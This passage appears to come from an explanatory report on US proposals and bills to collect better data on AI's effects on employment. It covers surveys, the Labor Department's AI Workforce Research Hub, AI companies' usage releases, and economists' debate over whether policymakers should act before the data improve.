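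The signatories also want a CPS supplement on AI, with questions about entry-level work and training. A supplement is a set of extra questions that interviewers ask the regular sample in a particular month. Beech lists two existing supplements, one on displaced workers every other January and an occasional one on contractors and temporary workers. An AI supplement could record a person's age, occupation and AI use together, which no regular official source does. About 40,000 households would answer at current response rates, while the university survey of workers' AI use reaches a few thousand people each time.

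Because CPS households return to the sample a year later, researchers could also check whether people who reported using AI at work were still in the same jobs. But a supplement would miss AI that employers use without their workers' knowledge. It would also provide little evidence of why graduates without jobs hadn't found work, since applicants rarely know why a company stopped hiring.

The signatories say less about O\*NET, the database of the tasks in each occupation. They call it critical for estimating AI exposure and ask the department to invest in it, but don't specify how. More frequent updates would help most, since some of the task data are 20 years old. Extracting tasks from online job advertisements might be a shortcut, and Beech reports that researchers have already done this on a large scale. But employers never intended to fill 18% to 22% of online listings, according to a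 2024 analysis she cites.

The letter contains nothing about which employers use AI. If the department had granted every request, researchers would have had better counts of young programmers and better descriptions of their work, but they still couldn't have compared hiring at companies that adopted AI with hiring at companies that didn't.

### Early response and scenario planning

The signatories give two uses for the data, one of which is to react quickly. If hospitals suddenly needed more workers who know how to use AI, training programs could adapt. If many retail workers over 50 lost their jobs to AI, Congress could update unemployment benefits and other support with that group in mind.

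The government doesn't always need to know why people lost their jobs to help them. A 55-year-old cashier who loses a job needs income whether the cause is AI or a recession. The cause matters more for retraining, because jobs lost to high interest rates may return when rates fall, while jobs taken over by AI probably won't. Better CPS data would show job losses sooner but wouldn't identify their cause.

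The other use is scenario planning, which means working out who would be affected by a change that may never happen. The letter's example is a rapid advance in AI and robotics that hits manufacturing workers. Planners could estimate how many of these workers live in each region, what they earn and how much education they have, then decide how to respond before there is an emergency.

Scenario planning is one way to use the missing data to deal with Cunningham's "fog", the difficulty of seeing what comes next. Detailed data on today's workers can show which towns would be in trouble if robots improved quickly, though not how fast robots will improve. Planners would still have to use judgment to choose the scenarios.

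### Requests that involve employers

Other people have asked for the employer data missing from the letter. GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published in December 2025, is a design for the AI Workforce Research Hub, a project that the White House had assigned to the Labor Department. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research organization. Its proposal has four parts:

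- AI developers would share anonymized statistics on how people use their products.
- Payroll and hiring companies, such as ADP, LinkedIn and Indeed, would share data on jobs, pay and skills.
- The government would add an AI supplement to the CPS and questions on AI spending to a yearly business survey, and keep the longer AI questions in its two-week business survey.
- A voluntary committee of economists would analyze the combined data and publish regular forecasts.

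The key step is to link data on AI use to data on employment in each occupation. Researchers could then see whether paralegals' employment fell after their AI use rose, not just whether paralegals have a high exposure score. This would improve on comparing more and less exposed occupations, but other factors, such as interest rates, could still distort the results.

To get around that, researchers need to compare employers. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center who signed the 2025 data letter, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the government should link businesses' survey answers to records of their hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The Census Bureau holds both sets of records, so this request may require less new data collection than any other.

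Palagashvili also wants employers to report each worker's occupation in the wage records they file with their states. This would fill the biggest gap in the national records built from those files. Beech reports that a growing number of states already collect extra details such as job titles, hours worked and job location.

Hours matter because without them the records show only total pay. If a designer's quarterly earnings fall from $15,000 to $12,000, the employer may have cut either the hourly rate or the hours by a fifth. AI could cause either cut, but workers would need different help in each case. Job titles need more work before they are useful, since one company's "associate" may be a lawyer and another's a shop assistant.

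At the hearing, Palagashvili also asked for a timely measure of new one-person businesses, to show whether AI is leading more people to work for themselves. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for standard definitions so that researchers "compare apples to apples", Roll Call reports.

Nine senators from both parties sent their own list of data requests in a March 2026 letter to the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI’s Impact*, 2026). Like the economists, they want AI questions in the CPS. They also want employers in the monthly job openings survey to report the occupations and wages of the people they hire and lose. That would add the breakdown by occupation that the survey lacks, although its small sample would limit the detail.

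The senators also want employers to report how many hires, job postings and layoffs are directly related to AI. Employers would find it hard to give an honest count. For example, a manager who leaves five jobs unfilled because business is slow and the remaining staff have chatbots may not know which reason came first.

Their last request is to add a new group of young people to the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows the same individuals for years. The data could eventually show whether graduates who missed out on a first job caught up later, but would come too late for an early response.

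Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist, has more ambitiously called for a "Manhattan Project" for real-time economic data, Yank-Jacobs reports. The name conveys scale and urgency but doesn't specify which records to collect. Other economists are experimenting with data scraped from the internet and regular interviews with workers. Fast data can still be hard to interpret. The university survey of workers' AI use is quick, for example, but nobody has yet explained its sharp drop in August 2026.

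### The AI Workforce Research Hub

The Hub is the government's largest step so far, although the economists' letter did not prompt it. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for the Hub in July 2025 and gave the Department of Labor the lead, with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis as partners. The department promised to create it.

The Labor Department has been slow to launch its AI workforce hub. Keith Sonderling, then deputy secretary, wrote in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* that it would open in January. In April 2026, Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, promised it in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). In August, Beech still described it as a plan.

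By then, the department had at least signed agreements. Sonderling, now acting secretary, named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing data and said the findings would be public, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). He said the reason was that "the government does not have the data."

The Department of Labor's official web page for the project, *AI workforce hub*, lists 41 founding partners that have committed to share data and insights. The page still describes the Hub in the future tense and contains no findings. The Hub has partners and signed agreements but is not yet a working source of public data.

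The list includes six of the ten companies that GovAI named as possible partners (OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, LinkedIn and Indeed) but not Anthropic, xAI, ADP or Revelio Labs. Without Anthropic and ADP, the Hub lacks the records of Claude use and the payroll records used in the Stanford study, two of the main private sources for the research so far. Workday and UKG, which also handle payroll for many employers, may partly make up for ADP's absence. But the department doesn't specify what each partner will provide, and a company could meet a promise of "data and insights" by supplying only a few charts.

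GovAI's design also included independent economists who would publish their own analyses. That safeguard would be valuable because the people running the Hub already have a view about how AI will affect jobs. Sonderling told Axios that he expected AI to assist workers and create new jobs, and many of the partners sell AI. This doesn't make the data wrong, but outsiders will want to see how the department chose and analyzed the data. Stockton told FedScoop that he wanted the Hub to become "the central source of truth" on AI and work and that labor unions were "a really important stakeholder," but none of the 41 partners is a union.

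The Hub could also do some of the scenario planning the economists wanted. The Action Plan calls for recurring analyses and for scenarios covering "a range of potential AI impact levels", which could include the large job losses Sonderling doubts.

### Changes to federal surveys

Federal agencies have made more progress in asking businesses about AI than in asking workers. The Census Bureau asks about AI in its two-week and yearly business surveys, but it has rewritten the main AI question in the two-week survey twice since late 2025, which makes the results harder to compare over time. BLS has begun to account for AI in its employment projections, and in August 2026 it published its own categories of AI exposure.

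The economists' most concrete request has not been met. More than a year after their letter, the Current Population Survey (CPS) sample was no larger and its response rate had fallen further. The AI questions they wanted in the CPS had still not been added at the end of July, when senators were urging support for a bill that would require them.

In an explanatory statement accompanying its 2026 budget law, Congress encouraged BLS to evaluate AI's effects on the economy, "including job loss, creation, and displacement". The passage, which the nine senators quote in their March letter, sets no deadline and provides no money for new surveys.

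In August 2026, a year after Trump fired McEntarfer, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, to lead the agency. According to Axios, he told senators that the public needs to know the agency's decisions are "driven by science rather than politics". Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh set up a task force in the summer of 2026 to explore new data sources beyond BLS that could give policymakers a faster picture of the economy. Such sources could show a downturn sooner, but they would help measure AI's effect on jobs only if they included workers' occupations or their employers' use of AI.

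### Three bills in Congress

Senators from both parties have introduced three bills on AI and workforce data. They differ mainly in who would have to report, and none has become law.

| Bill | What it would collect | Is reporting compulsory? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs, hiring and retraining that employers link to AI | Yes, for major companies and federal agencies | Introduced November 2025 |
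| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Survey answers, movements between occupations, AI usage, AI's role in mass layoffs | Only for mass layoffs | Introduced December 2025, Senate hearing July 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | How people use AI, by task and place | No | Introduced April 2026 |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, wrote the most demanding bill. It would require certain companies and agencies to report regularly to the Labor Department on how AI was affecting their workforce, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). The department would publish the results every quarter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025).

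Compulsory reporting would cover companies that prefer not to disclose this information. But these companies would still have to decide which changes were due to AI, and like economists, they don't know what would have happened without it. The reports would be more useful if they also included facts such as total headcount by occupation, so that researchers could judge the cause for themselves.

Warner's other bill, S. 4476 (U.S. Senate, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, 2026), would instead make reporting voluntary. Companies could send the Labor Department summaries of how people use AI, including up to two years of past data, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). They could not include information that identifies individuals. The government would have 180 days to set up the system and could not hold a company's decision about taking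 part against it.

*Budd, Warner Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact* (2026), an announcement from Sen. Ted Budd's office, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Brynjolfsson as supporters of the bill. Their support makes participation by the largest AI developers more likely, but the bill would mostly produce data on AI usage, not on jobs. In the same announcement, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, says that more than 100,000 Americans have already lost their jobs to AI-driven layoffs and that better data are needed to understand what is happening. The announcement gives no source for his figure, which shows why jobs data matter.

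### What the PREPARE Act would change

The third bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, comes closest to what economists have requested. Republican Jim Banks introduced it with Maggie Hassan, John Hickenlooper and Jon Husted, and it had a hearing on July 29, 2026 (Rogers, 2026, *Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers*). The bill would require the Labor Department to set up the Hub within 90 days, giving the project a legal basis for four years instead of leaving it to the administration's plans.

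Within a year, the Census Bureau and BLS would have to add or improve AI questions in five surveys, including the CPS and the two-week business survey. The questions would cover the type of AI, how often and how intensively people use it, and which tasks it affects most. The answers could separate light users from heavy ones, which the regular yes-or-no question can't do.

The Census Bureau would also publish figures on how workers move between at least 15 occupations that AI may affect. If employment of paralegals fell, the figures might show whether they were becoming legal secretaries, accountants or delivery drivers. The bureau could produce the figures using payroll companies' data and pilot projects with states that collect job titles. If it concluded that the project was impractical or cost much more than it was worth, it could publish an explanation instead.

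For another set of at least 15 occupations, the government would have to forecast employment two, four and eight years ahead. It would normally publish a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. If the forecasters judged their uncertainty well, actual employment would fall within that range about 60% of the time. The government would later have to publish a score for each forecast.

This is the most direct answer to the "fog" in any of the bills, because the public could see how uncertain the forecasters were and whether they deserved to be trusted. Scoring them would be hard because the forecasts must leave out future recessions, wars and pandemics, and the evaluators must try to adjust for any that occur. After a recession, for example, they would have to estimate another counterfactual, what employment would have been without it.

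The bill would also change the notices that larger employers must give before mass layoffs. If AI was a substantial factor, the employer would have to describe how it used AI and estimate what share of the job losses AI caused. A company laying off 600 people might attribute 40% of the losses, or 240 jobs, to AI. An honest estimate would satisfy the law even if it were wrong. The employer could also conclude that AI wasn't a substantial factor and report nothing about it. Jobs that companies cut by not hiring would still go unreported.

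The bill would authorize a modest $53.5 million over five fiscal years, including $18 million for the occupational forecasts, the largest item. It provides no extra money for the Hub, the new survey questions or the figures on movements between occupations, so agencies would have to fund these from existing budgets at a time when BLS is struggling to maintain its current surveys. The bill also doesn't enlarge the CPS sample. Congress would still have to approve the authorized funds separately before agencies could spend them.

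The bill had not passed by December 2026. Bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January, so the sponsors of all three may have to reintroduce them.

### States and other countries

Without waiting for Congress, some states already collect job titles and hours in their wage records. Palagashvili wants this kind of system nationwide. Records from only some states can't produce a national figure.

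Other governments have gone further on some of these requests. The British government's survey of AI adoption measures how heavily businesses use AI as well as whether they use it. In Denmark, researchers have linked surveys about AI to employment records, much as economists want the Census Bureau to do.

Comparisons between countries are still rare. Beech describes a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The survey found that 90% of the US firms used software to do part of a manager's job, such as giving instructions or monitoring staff. Such software doesn't necessarily use generative AI, so this figure can't be compared with the Census Bureau's adoption rate.

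Other countries haven't solved the problem of slow data either. Yank-Jacobs reports that Pedro Serodio, an economist who studied AI's effects on jobs in the UK, wrote that official statistics were never meant to show month by month which tasks AI is taking over. Linked records like Denmark's can help explain what happened at an employer, but they still take time to arrive.

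## What data have AI companies been asked to share, and what do they publish?

"We Must Act Now" calls on "technology leaders" to act but doesn't ask them for any specific data. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the 2025 data letter, which went to the Labor Secretary and dealt with government data. Yet AI developers have records that no statistical agency has, such as which businesses pay for their products, when they started, and how much they use them. Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, told Axios in an August interview that the big technology companies and the large employers that AI will affect most have the data.

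Detailed requests for these records are rare, and only one seems to come from an organizer of the statement.

### Requests for usage records

That request is in Brookings' *Counting AI*, which Brynjolfsson wrote with the economist Christos Makridis earlier in 2026. They propose a Generative AI Intensity Index based on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. AI providers already count tokens. Under the proposal, they would convert the counts into a common unit that also covers other output, such as images, and report totals by industry and region without identifying any customer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, could set the rules for counting.

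Makridis and Brynjolfsson see the index as an early warning. If AI use surged in legal services, for example, local training programs could prepare before jobs disappeared.

But tokens are a rough guide to how much work AI does. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, work conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. An industry's token count could therefore rise fifteenfold because its staff asked 15 times as many questions, or because they switched from asking questions to building apps. The count also includes the model's internal reasoning, so a new model that reasons for longer would raise the index even if people used it for the same work.

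In June 2026, Goldschlag called for data that researchers can connect to jobs. He recommended that AI companies and statistical agencies sign agreements to match the companies' business customers to employment records, and that the companies adopt a standard method for sorting conversations into tasks. In its December 2025 design for the AI Workforce Research Hub, GovAI asked developers only for anonymized usage statistics.

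The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), the voluntary reporting bill from Warner and Budd, suggests reporting data by broad category, such as writing, coding or translation, and by state or metropolitan area. The Labor Secretary would set the categories after public comment, which should make figures from different companies easier to compare. The figures would still provide little information about jobs, since "writing" covers both a novelist's dialogue and an insurer's letters to its customers.

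### What Anthropic publishes

Since 2025, Anthropic has published several Economic Index reports on how people use Claude. The first sorted conversations by task and occupation and found that software development and writing made up about half of usage. In September 2025, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* added figures for all US states and more than 150 countries. It also covered business use for the first time, using data from the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software.

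Anthropic published two more reports in early 2026. In January, Anthropic (2026) explained that its Claude.ai data capture use by consumers, while its API data mostly capture use by businesses. The March report (Anthropic, 2026) covered one week, February 5 to 12.

Since the June report, Anthropic has sampled conversations every day and released monthly figures that separate API use from chat and Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. The report also classifies what Claude produced, whether it was for work, personal use or coursework, and how much Claude decided on its own. Anthropic releases the datasets under an open license. Its dashboard, which covers every US state and hundreds of occupations, was still dated June 26 in November.

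The API figures include only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic. If a bank reaches Claude through a cloud provider, its use doesn't count.

Anthropic also can't be sure what job a user has, and inferring it from the user's tasks would miss most managers. Managers made up 23% of respondents to its survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things, such as writing code or drafting documents.

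For that survey, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions, using a system designed to protect their privacy. This shows that developers can connect usage to information about workers. But the respondents were far from typical. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, but the survey only began in April 2026, so it can't yet show how many did.

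Anthropic has released hiring data for one named employer, itself. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior roles made up a shrinking share of the company's technical openings as its use of AI agents grew. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In November, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) published interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring.

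Both results fit the evidence from payroll records that AI's effects, if any, appear first in hiring. But Anthropic is a fast-growing AI developer whose staffing needs may have changed for other reasons, and the 58 companies were all its customers.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2025, OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use, which found that writing was the most common work task. Neither that study nor Microsoft's study of Copilot conversations shows what happened to employment at the companies where people used these chatbots.

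In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) also invited outside researchers to propose projects for its Economic Research Exchange, whose topics include how AI changes hiring and which occupations are losing or gaining work. Each chosen project receives access to approved usage data under a nondisclosure agreement, but OpenAI will not share any conversations. Each also receives $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant. OpenAI planned to choose projects by July 31, and most will run two months to a year, so many are probably unfinished.

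The researchers design and analyze their own studies, but must share interim findings and coordinate publication with OpenAI. OpenAI's stated reasons include accuracy, privacy and "appropriate context". The last reason gives the company wide discretion, much more than ADP has in its review of the Stanford payroll study.

OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange* page also lists academics who work inside the company, including economists in residence from Carnegie Mellon University and the Wharton School. They may see the data in more detail than outsiders do, but other economists can't repeat their work without the same access. Anyone can reanalyze Anthropic's public files, but they contain only totals.

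### What is still missing

None of these releases shows how much particular employers use AI, apart from Anthropic's study of itself. They also don't break business use down by industry, and Goldschlag doubts that developers have the information to do so. For example, a supermarket chain's stores, warehouses and software team may all use one AI account billed to its head office, so the developer can't tell how much of that use to count as retail.

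The companies also use different categories. Anthropic sorts Claude conversations into O\*NET tasks, while Microsoft's scores use broader work activities, so an economist can't simply add up paralegals' use of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. Someone who uses all three would also appear in three datasets.

The public releases also are not linked to payroll or tax records. Even the GitHub Copilot study, which used GitHub's own sales records, relied mainly on LinkedIn profiles for employment data.

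### How a match could work

The Census Bureau could connect AI companies' customer records to official employment records without publishing anything about a particular business. Goldschlag's recommendations suggest an arrangement like this:

1. Each AI developer sends the bureau a list of its business accounts, with each customer's name, address, start date and monthly usage. The conversations stay with the developer.
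2. Bureau staff match the accounts to their own list of employers, much as they already do with businesses named in patent records, and replace the names with codes.
3. They add the quarterly LEHD records of each employer's workers.
4. Approved researchers analyze the linked file in a secure federal research data center, and the bureau releases only totals for large groups.

Suppose the bureau did this for 3,000 accounting firms of similar size and compared their employment of people aged 22 to 25 over two years.

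| AI use (invented figures) | Firms | Young workers at the start | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 400 | 8,000 | 6,800 | −15% |
| Light | 900 | 18,000 | 17,100 | −5% |
| No matched account | 1,700 | 34,000 | 32,300 | −5% |

A survey that asked only whether firms used AI would group heavy and light users together. Across that group, the young workforce fell by 8%, just 3 points more than at firms that didn't use AI. The usage records show that the fall was 10 points larger at heavy users than at non-users, and the same at light users as at non-users.

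The start dates would let researchers check whether the 400 heavy users were already shrinking before they bought AI. With LEHD, they could also see whether these firms hired fewer young people or lost more of them, and whether those who left found other jobs. But firms under pressure to cut costs might buy more AI and hire fewer graduates, so researchers would still need something like the GitHub Copilot study's contract dates to separate AI's effect from the effect of cost-cutting.

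Goldschlag suggests filling in the occupations missing from LEHD with those people list on their income tax returns. Researchers at several institutions have already combined these entries with census survey answers to build a large occupational database. Washington state has begun collecting occupations from employers instead.

To get faster figures, Goldschlag proposes adding the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database used for other purposes, because employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days. The directory would be especially useful if AI mainly affects hiring.

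The match would work much better if all the large developers took part. If only Anthropic did, a firm that used ChatGPT all day would count as having no account. Suppose a quarter of the 1,700 firms in the last row were heavy users of another company's AI, and their young workforce also fell by 15%. If the rest still lost 5%, the row's overall fall would be 7.5%, and the gap with known heavy users would shrink from 10 points to 7.5. Employees' personal accounts and AI built into other software would cause similar errors.

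### Privacy, trade secrets and selective release

The bureau wouldn't need anyone's conversations, which removes the most serious privacy risk. But a customer's name and usage are sensitive too, and an AI company may have promised to keep them confidential. Goldschlag acknowledges that some of his recommendations would require changes to data-sharing rules.

Even a total can reveal information about a single business. If one large firm employed nearly all the young accountants at heavy AI users in a small state, the state's total would show roughly how many that firm employed. The bureau withholds such figures, including about 28% of those in the state tables of its two-week business survey.

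Totals could also reveal trade secrets. If only OpenAI and Anthropic took part, each could subtract its own usage from the total for an industry and learn its rival's usage in that industry. The bureau would need more participants and would have to withhold totals that came mostly from one or two of them.

Selective release may be harder to prevent while sharing is voluntary. A developer could publish figures showing that AI helps workers and withhold figures showing that the customers who use its AI most stopped hiring. Even without meaning to be selective, it could change its methods or stop publishing when it no longer benefited from the work. Anthropic had good reasons to change its sampling in June 2026, but such changes make successive reports harder to compare.

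An agency could reduce the problem by setting the definitions and release dates in advance and publishing the results itself. Developers would then have to agree to take part before they knew what the data showed. The Labor Department has promised to publish what it learns from its agreements with technology companies, but Sonderling did not say in his comments to Axios who would decide which findings to release.

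### Who has a stake in the results?

Some of the statement's signatories work for companies that sell AI. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counted ten signatories affiliated with Anthropic and six with OpenAI when the statement came out, together less than 8% of the total. The technology investors Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla also signed.

Three of the four organizers also have or had ties to the industry. Korinek is head of Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, according to Buie-Moltz. He is also lead author of the technical report behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, in which wages and job prospects worsen for knowledge workers if AI makes the economy grow faster than ever before. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which helps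 businesses adopt AI. Cunningham, now at METR, co-authored OpenAI's ChatGPT study.

In its press release, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab mentioned Korinek's leave at Anthropic but gave only Brynjolfsson's Stanford positions. It should also have disclosed his stake in Workhelix.

These interests could push findings in either direction. An AI company benefits if customers believe its product can do a lot of work, but it may face new rules if voters believe the product takes jobs. Google's economists blamed interest rates more than AI for the fall in job advertisements, while Anthropic's found signs that AI had slowed the hiring of young people. A study reporting fewer jobs for beginners could make AI look powerful to Workhelix's potential clients, or make them nervous about using it.

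A financial interest is a reason to check a result. The statement offers predictions and no data, so its signatories' financial ties matter mainly to readers who give weight to who signed it. Most of the signatories are not from AI companies. The payroll study has some outside support, because a Census Bureau survey shows a similar decline in white-collar industries. The companies' usage data are harder to verify. Outsiders can download Anthropic's totals but not the conversations behind them, so they have to trust the company's sampling and its classification of each task.

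## Should policymakers act before the data improve?

The organizers of "We Must Act Now" argue that governments should not wait for certainty about AI's effects. Critics reply that governments acting in ignorance could do more damage than AI. That ignorance is a good reason to be careful about steering the technology itself, but a poor reason to put off collecting data or repairing unemployment insurance.

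### The case for not waiting

Korinek's warning against waiting for certainty assumes that AI may transform the economy in years instead of decades, that institutions take a long time to build, and that evidence of harm appears after the harm has occurred.

An occupation can shrink with few layoffs if it shrinks slowly. Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation, 5% of them leave each year, and AI reduces the number employers need by 40%. Over ten years, employers could make that cut by not replacing people who leave, though they would hire no beginners in that time. If the change took two years, only about 10,000 people would leave on their own, and employers would lay off the other 30,000.

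Whether AI will move that fast is the least certain part of the argument. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee doubts that AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites research by Charles Jones showing that output per person has grown fairly steadily for 150 years, despite many important inventions. But a single occupation can change suddenly even while national growth stays steady.

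The government has a mixed record of acting quickly. The Labor Department's AI Workforce Research Hub still had no public findings more than a year after the White House called for it. But during the COVID recession, the government quickly expanded unemployment insurance to cover, temporarily, people it normally excludes. Some of them then waited months for their money, and overloaded state systems made errors and paid fraudulent claims. Benefits systems can't be modernized quickly, even though Congress can evidently pass a law quickly.

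The best-supported premise is that evidence comes late. Official jobs data take months to appear, and then people have to interpret them. Dynan and colleagues cite the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that hurt American manufacturing in the 2000s. Much of the policy debate began only after the damage was entrenched. Employment in the affected areas generally recovered later, but almost entirely because new people entered those labor markets, and few people who had lost jobs found new ones there. Anyone watching only the local employment totals would have thought the displaced workers had recovered too.

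Waiting could also make some policies impossible. Dynan and colleagues warn that if most of the income from AI goes to people who own capital, those owners may become powerful enough to block changes by the time the data are clear.

All this supports preparing for large job losses, but it doesn't tell governments which preparations would help.

### Cochrane's objection

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied to the statement in a post on X with "You must be kidding". He wrote that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", Axios reports. He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and he blamed the people who steered nuclear power for destroying it.

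He made his case more fully on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Economists are supposed to identify a market failure and show that regulation would fix it before they call for regulation, and he thinks the signatories did neither. He argues that vague fears held back nuclear power and, in Europe, genetically modified crops for a generation, and that they often help businesses that want protection from competitors. He says most people found other work after every earlier invention, and that if AI turns out differently, governments can react "in real time if and when" problems occur.

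Nuclear power and genetically modified crops show that governments can suppress a useful technology. They are weaker evidence on whether governments can make a technology better for workers, because the fears about them concerned safety. Cochrane also accepted one counterexample, the government's advance purchases of mRNA vaccines. But officials knew exactly what they wanted to buy then, and nobody can specify AI that complements workers as clearly.

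Cochrane's historical examples are also more reassuring about economies than about individual workers. A study that Dynan's team cites found that a decade after American telephone companies installed automatic switches, former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. Cochrane himself notes that skilled weavers lost wages to automated looms.

The weakest part of Cochrane's case is the plan to react in real time, because it requires data that governments don't have. He compares AI to aviation, where people fixed safety problems as they arose. But a job that a company never advertised is much harder to notice than a plane crash. Cochrane sees little need for more research because economists already write so many papers about AI, but more papers wouldn't link the Census Bureau's AI survey to its employment records. A government that waits needs that link even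 more than one that acts early.

His question about market failure also has at least two plausible answers. The first is that companies as a group train too few beginners, because each may lose the people it trains to a competitor. Junior staff partly offset the expense of their training by doing useful routine work, and if AI takes over that work, the shortfall could grow. The second is a distortion that the government created. Research by Acemoglu and others finds that the US tax code favors investment in capital over employment. An employer pays payroll tax on a clerk's wages but not on the software that replaces the clerk. Both problems are older than generative AI, and a government could address either without predicting what AI will do.

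Agrawal partly anticipated Cochrane's objection in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab press release, saying that whether AI raises living standards or concentrates wealth "is not predetermined" and depends on how people redesign their institutions. That is a reason to care about the choice, but Cochrane doubts whether governments can choose well.

McAfee takes a position between them. He calls the statement's last clause "upstream governance", meaning rules made before anyone knows the effects. His rewrite replaces the call to steer AI with a call to build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". Those capabilities have to exist before anyone needs them, so he wants some early action too.

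### Kurz and Acemoglu on direction

Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed the statement, had the opposite complaint. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that it was "too weak" because it sets no principle for the government to follow. He argues that companies can choose how to design AI and should design it to augment workers rather than replace them.

The statement's closing words point in that direction but give officials no rule to apply. Kurz's principle would also be hard to apply, because software that lets a shop owner do the accounts augments the owner and replaces the bookkeeper.

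Acemoglu has written about this for longer and more specifically. He describes the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas, as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". In a February 2026 paper for The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at Brookings, he, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed nine ways for governments to encourage "pro-worker AI". Their proposals include concentrating on fields such as health care and education, where they already see many opportunities, and building AI expertise in government.

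Acemoglu doesn't rely on extreme forecasts. He told Guggenheim that it was "still unrealistic" to expect AI agents to do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a prediction he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But he thought that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption "would be huge".

In the quotation, Acemoglu is talking about what AI will be able to do, but Guggenheim's summary presents this as a forecast that AI will displace 10% of jobs. It also matters whether he means tasks or jobs. Employers might not lay anyone off if AI did a tenth of everyone's tasks, but a tenth of workers could lose their jobs if it did all of theirs. Cutting 10% of jobs over ten years would be about 1% a year, roughly four times the pace executives expected in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

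Noah Smith, who refused to sign, thinks steering is close to impossible. In *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he argues that inventors can't know whether businesses will use a technology to help workers or replace them. In 1765, James Watt couldn't have foreseen most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary, but hiring and pay for radiologists rose. Smith expects that if a panel of experts chose which kinds of AI to encourage, it would reward and punish inventors more or less at random.

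Smith's argument is persuasive against officials picking particular inventions. It is weaker against removing a tax advantage for automation, because that change doesn't require a forecast. Companies would still decide whether a clerk or a program did the work better.

### What each kind of action requires

Policymakers can collect better data even if they know almost nothing about AI's effects. If AI displaces few workers, the government will have spent some money and businesses will have spent some time filling out forms, but the data will still be useful for studying recessions and trade.

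Protections that pay out only when people lose work or income require somewhat more information. Of these, unemployment insurance requires the least, because it covers laid-off workers whatever the cause. It generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab argues for repairing it in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*. She points out that if Congress had believed Hinton and subsidized radiologists' wages or retraining, it would have spent the money on people who didn't need it.

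But Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that the program is meant for temporary job loss, not for long-term changes in the kinds of work available. Someone whose occupation is disappearing may need more than six months to retrain. Congress could extend the benefits, but Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that people search harder as their benefits run out.

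Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone's new job pays less than the old one. Under a federal program for workers over 50 who lost jobs because of trade, the government paid half the difference for up to two years. By that formula, someone who went from earning $80,000 to $60,000 would get $10,000 a year. Studies of the program found that eligible workers were more likely to be employed after losing their jobs, and that their long-run earnings were not notably different. The program's authorization has lapsed, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can claim.

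If Congress limited wage insurance to workers displaced by AI, officials would have to determine why each person lost a job, which economists struggle to do even for whole occupations. Dynan and colleagues suggest relying on visible signs instead, such as a mass layoff, a shrinking occupation or a large drop in pay.

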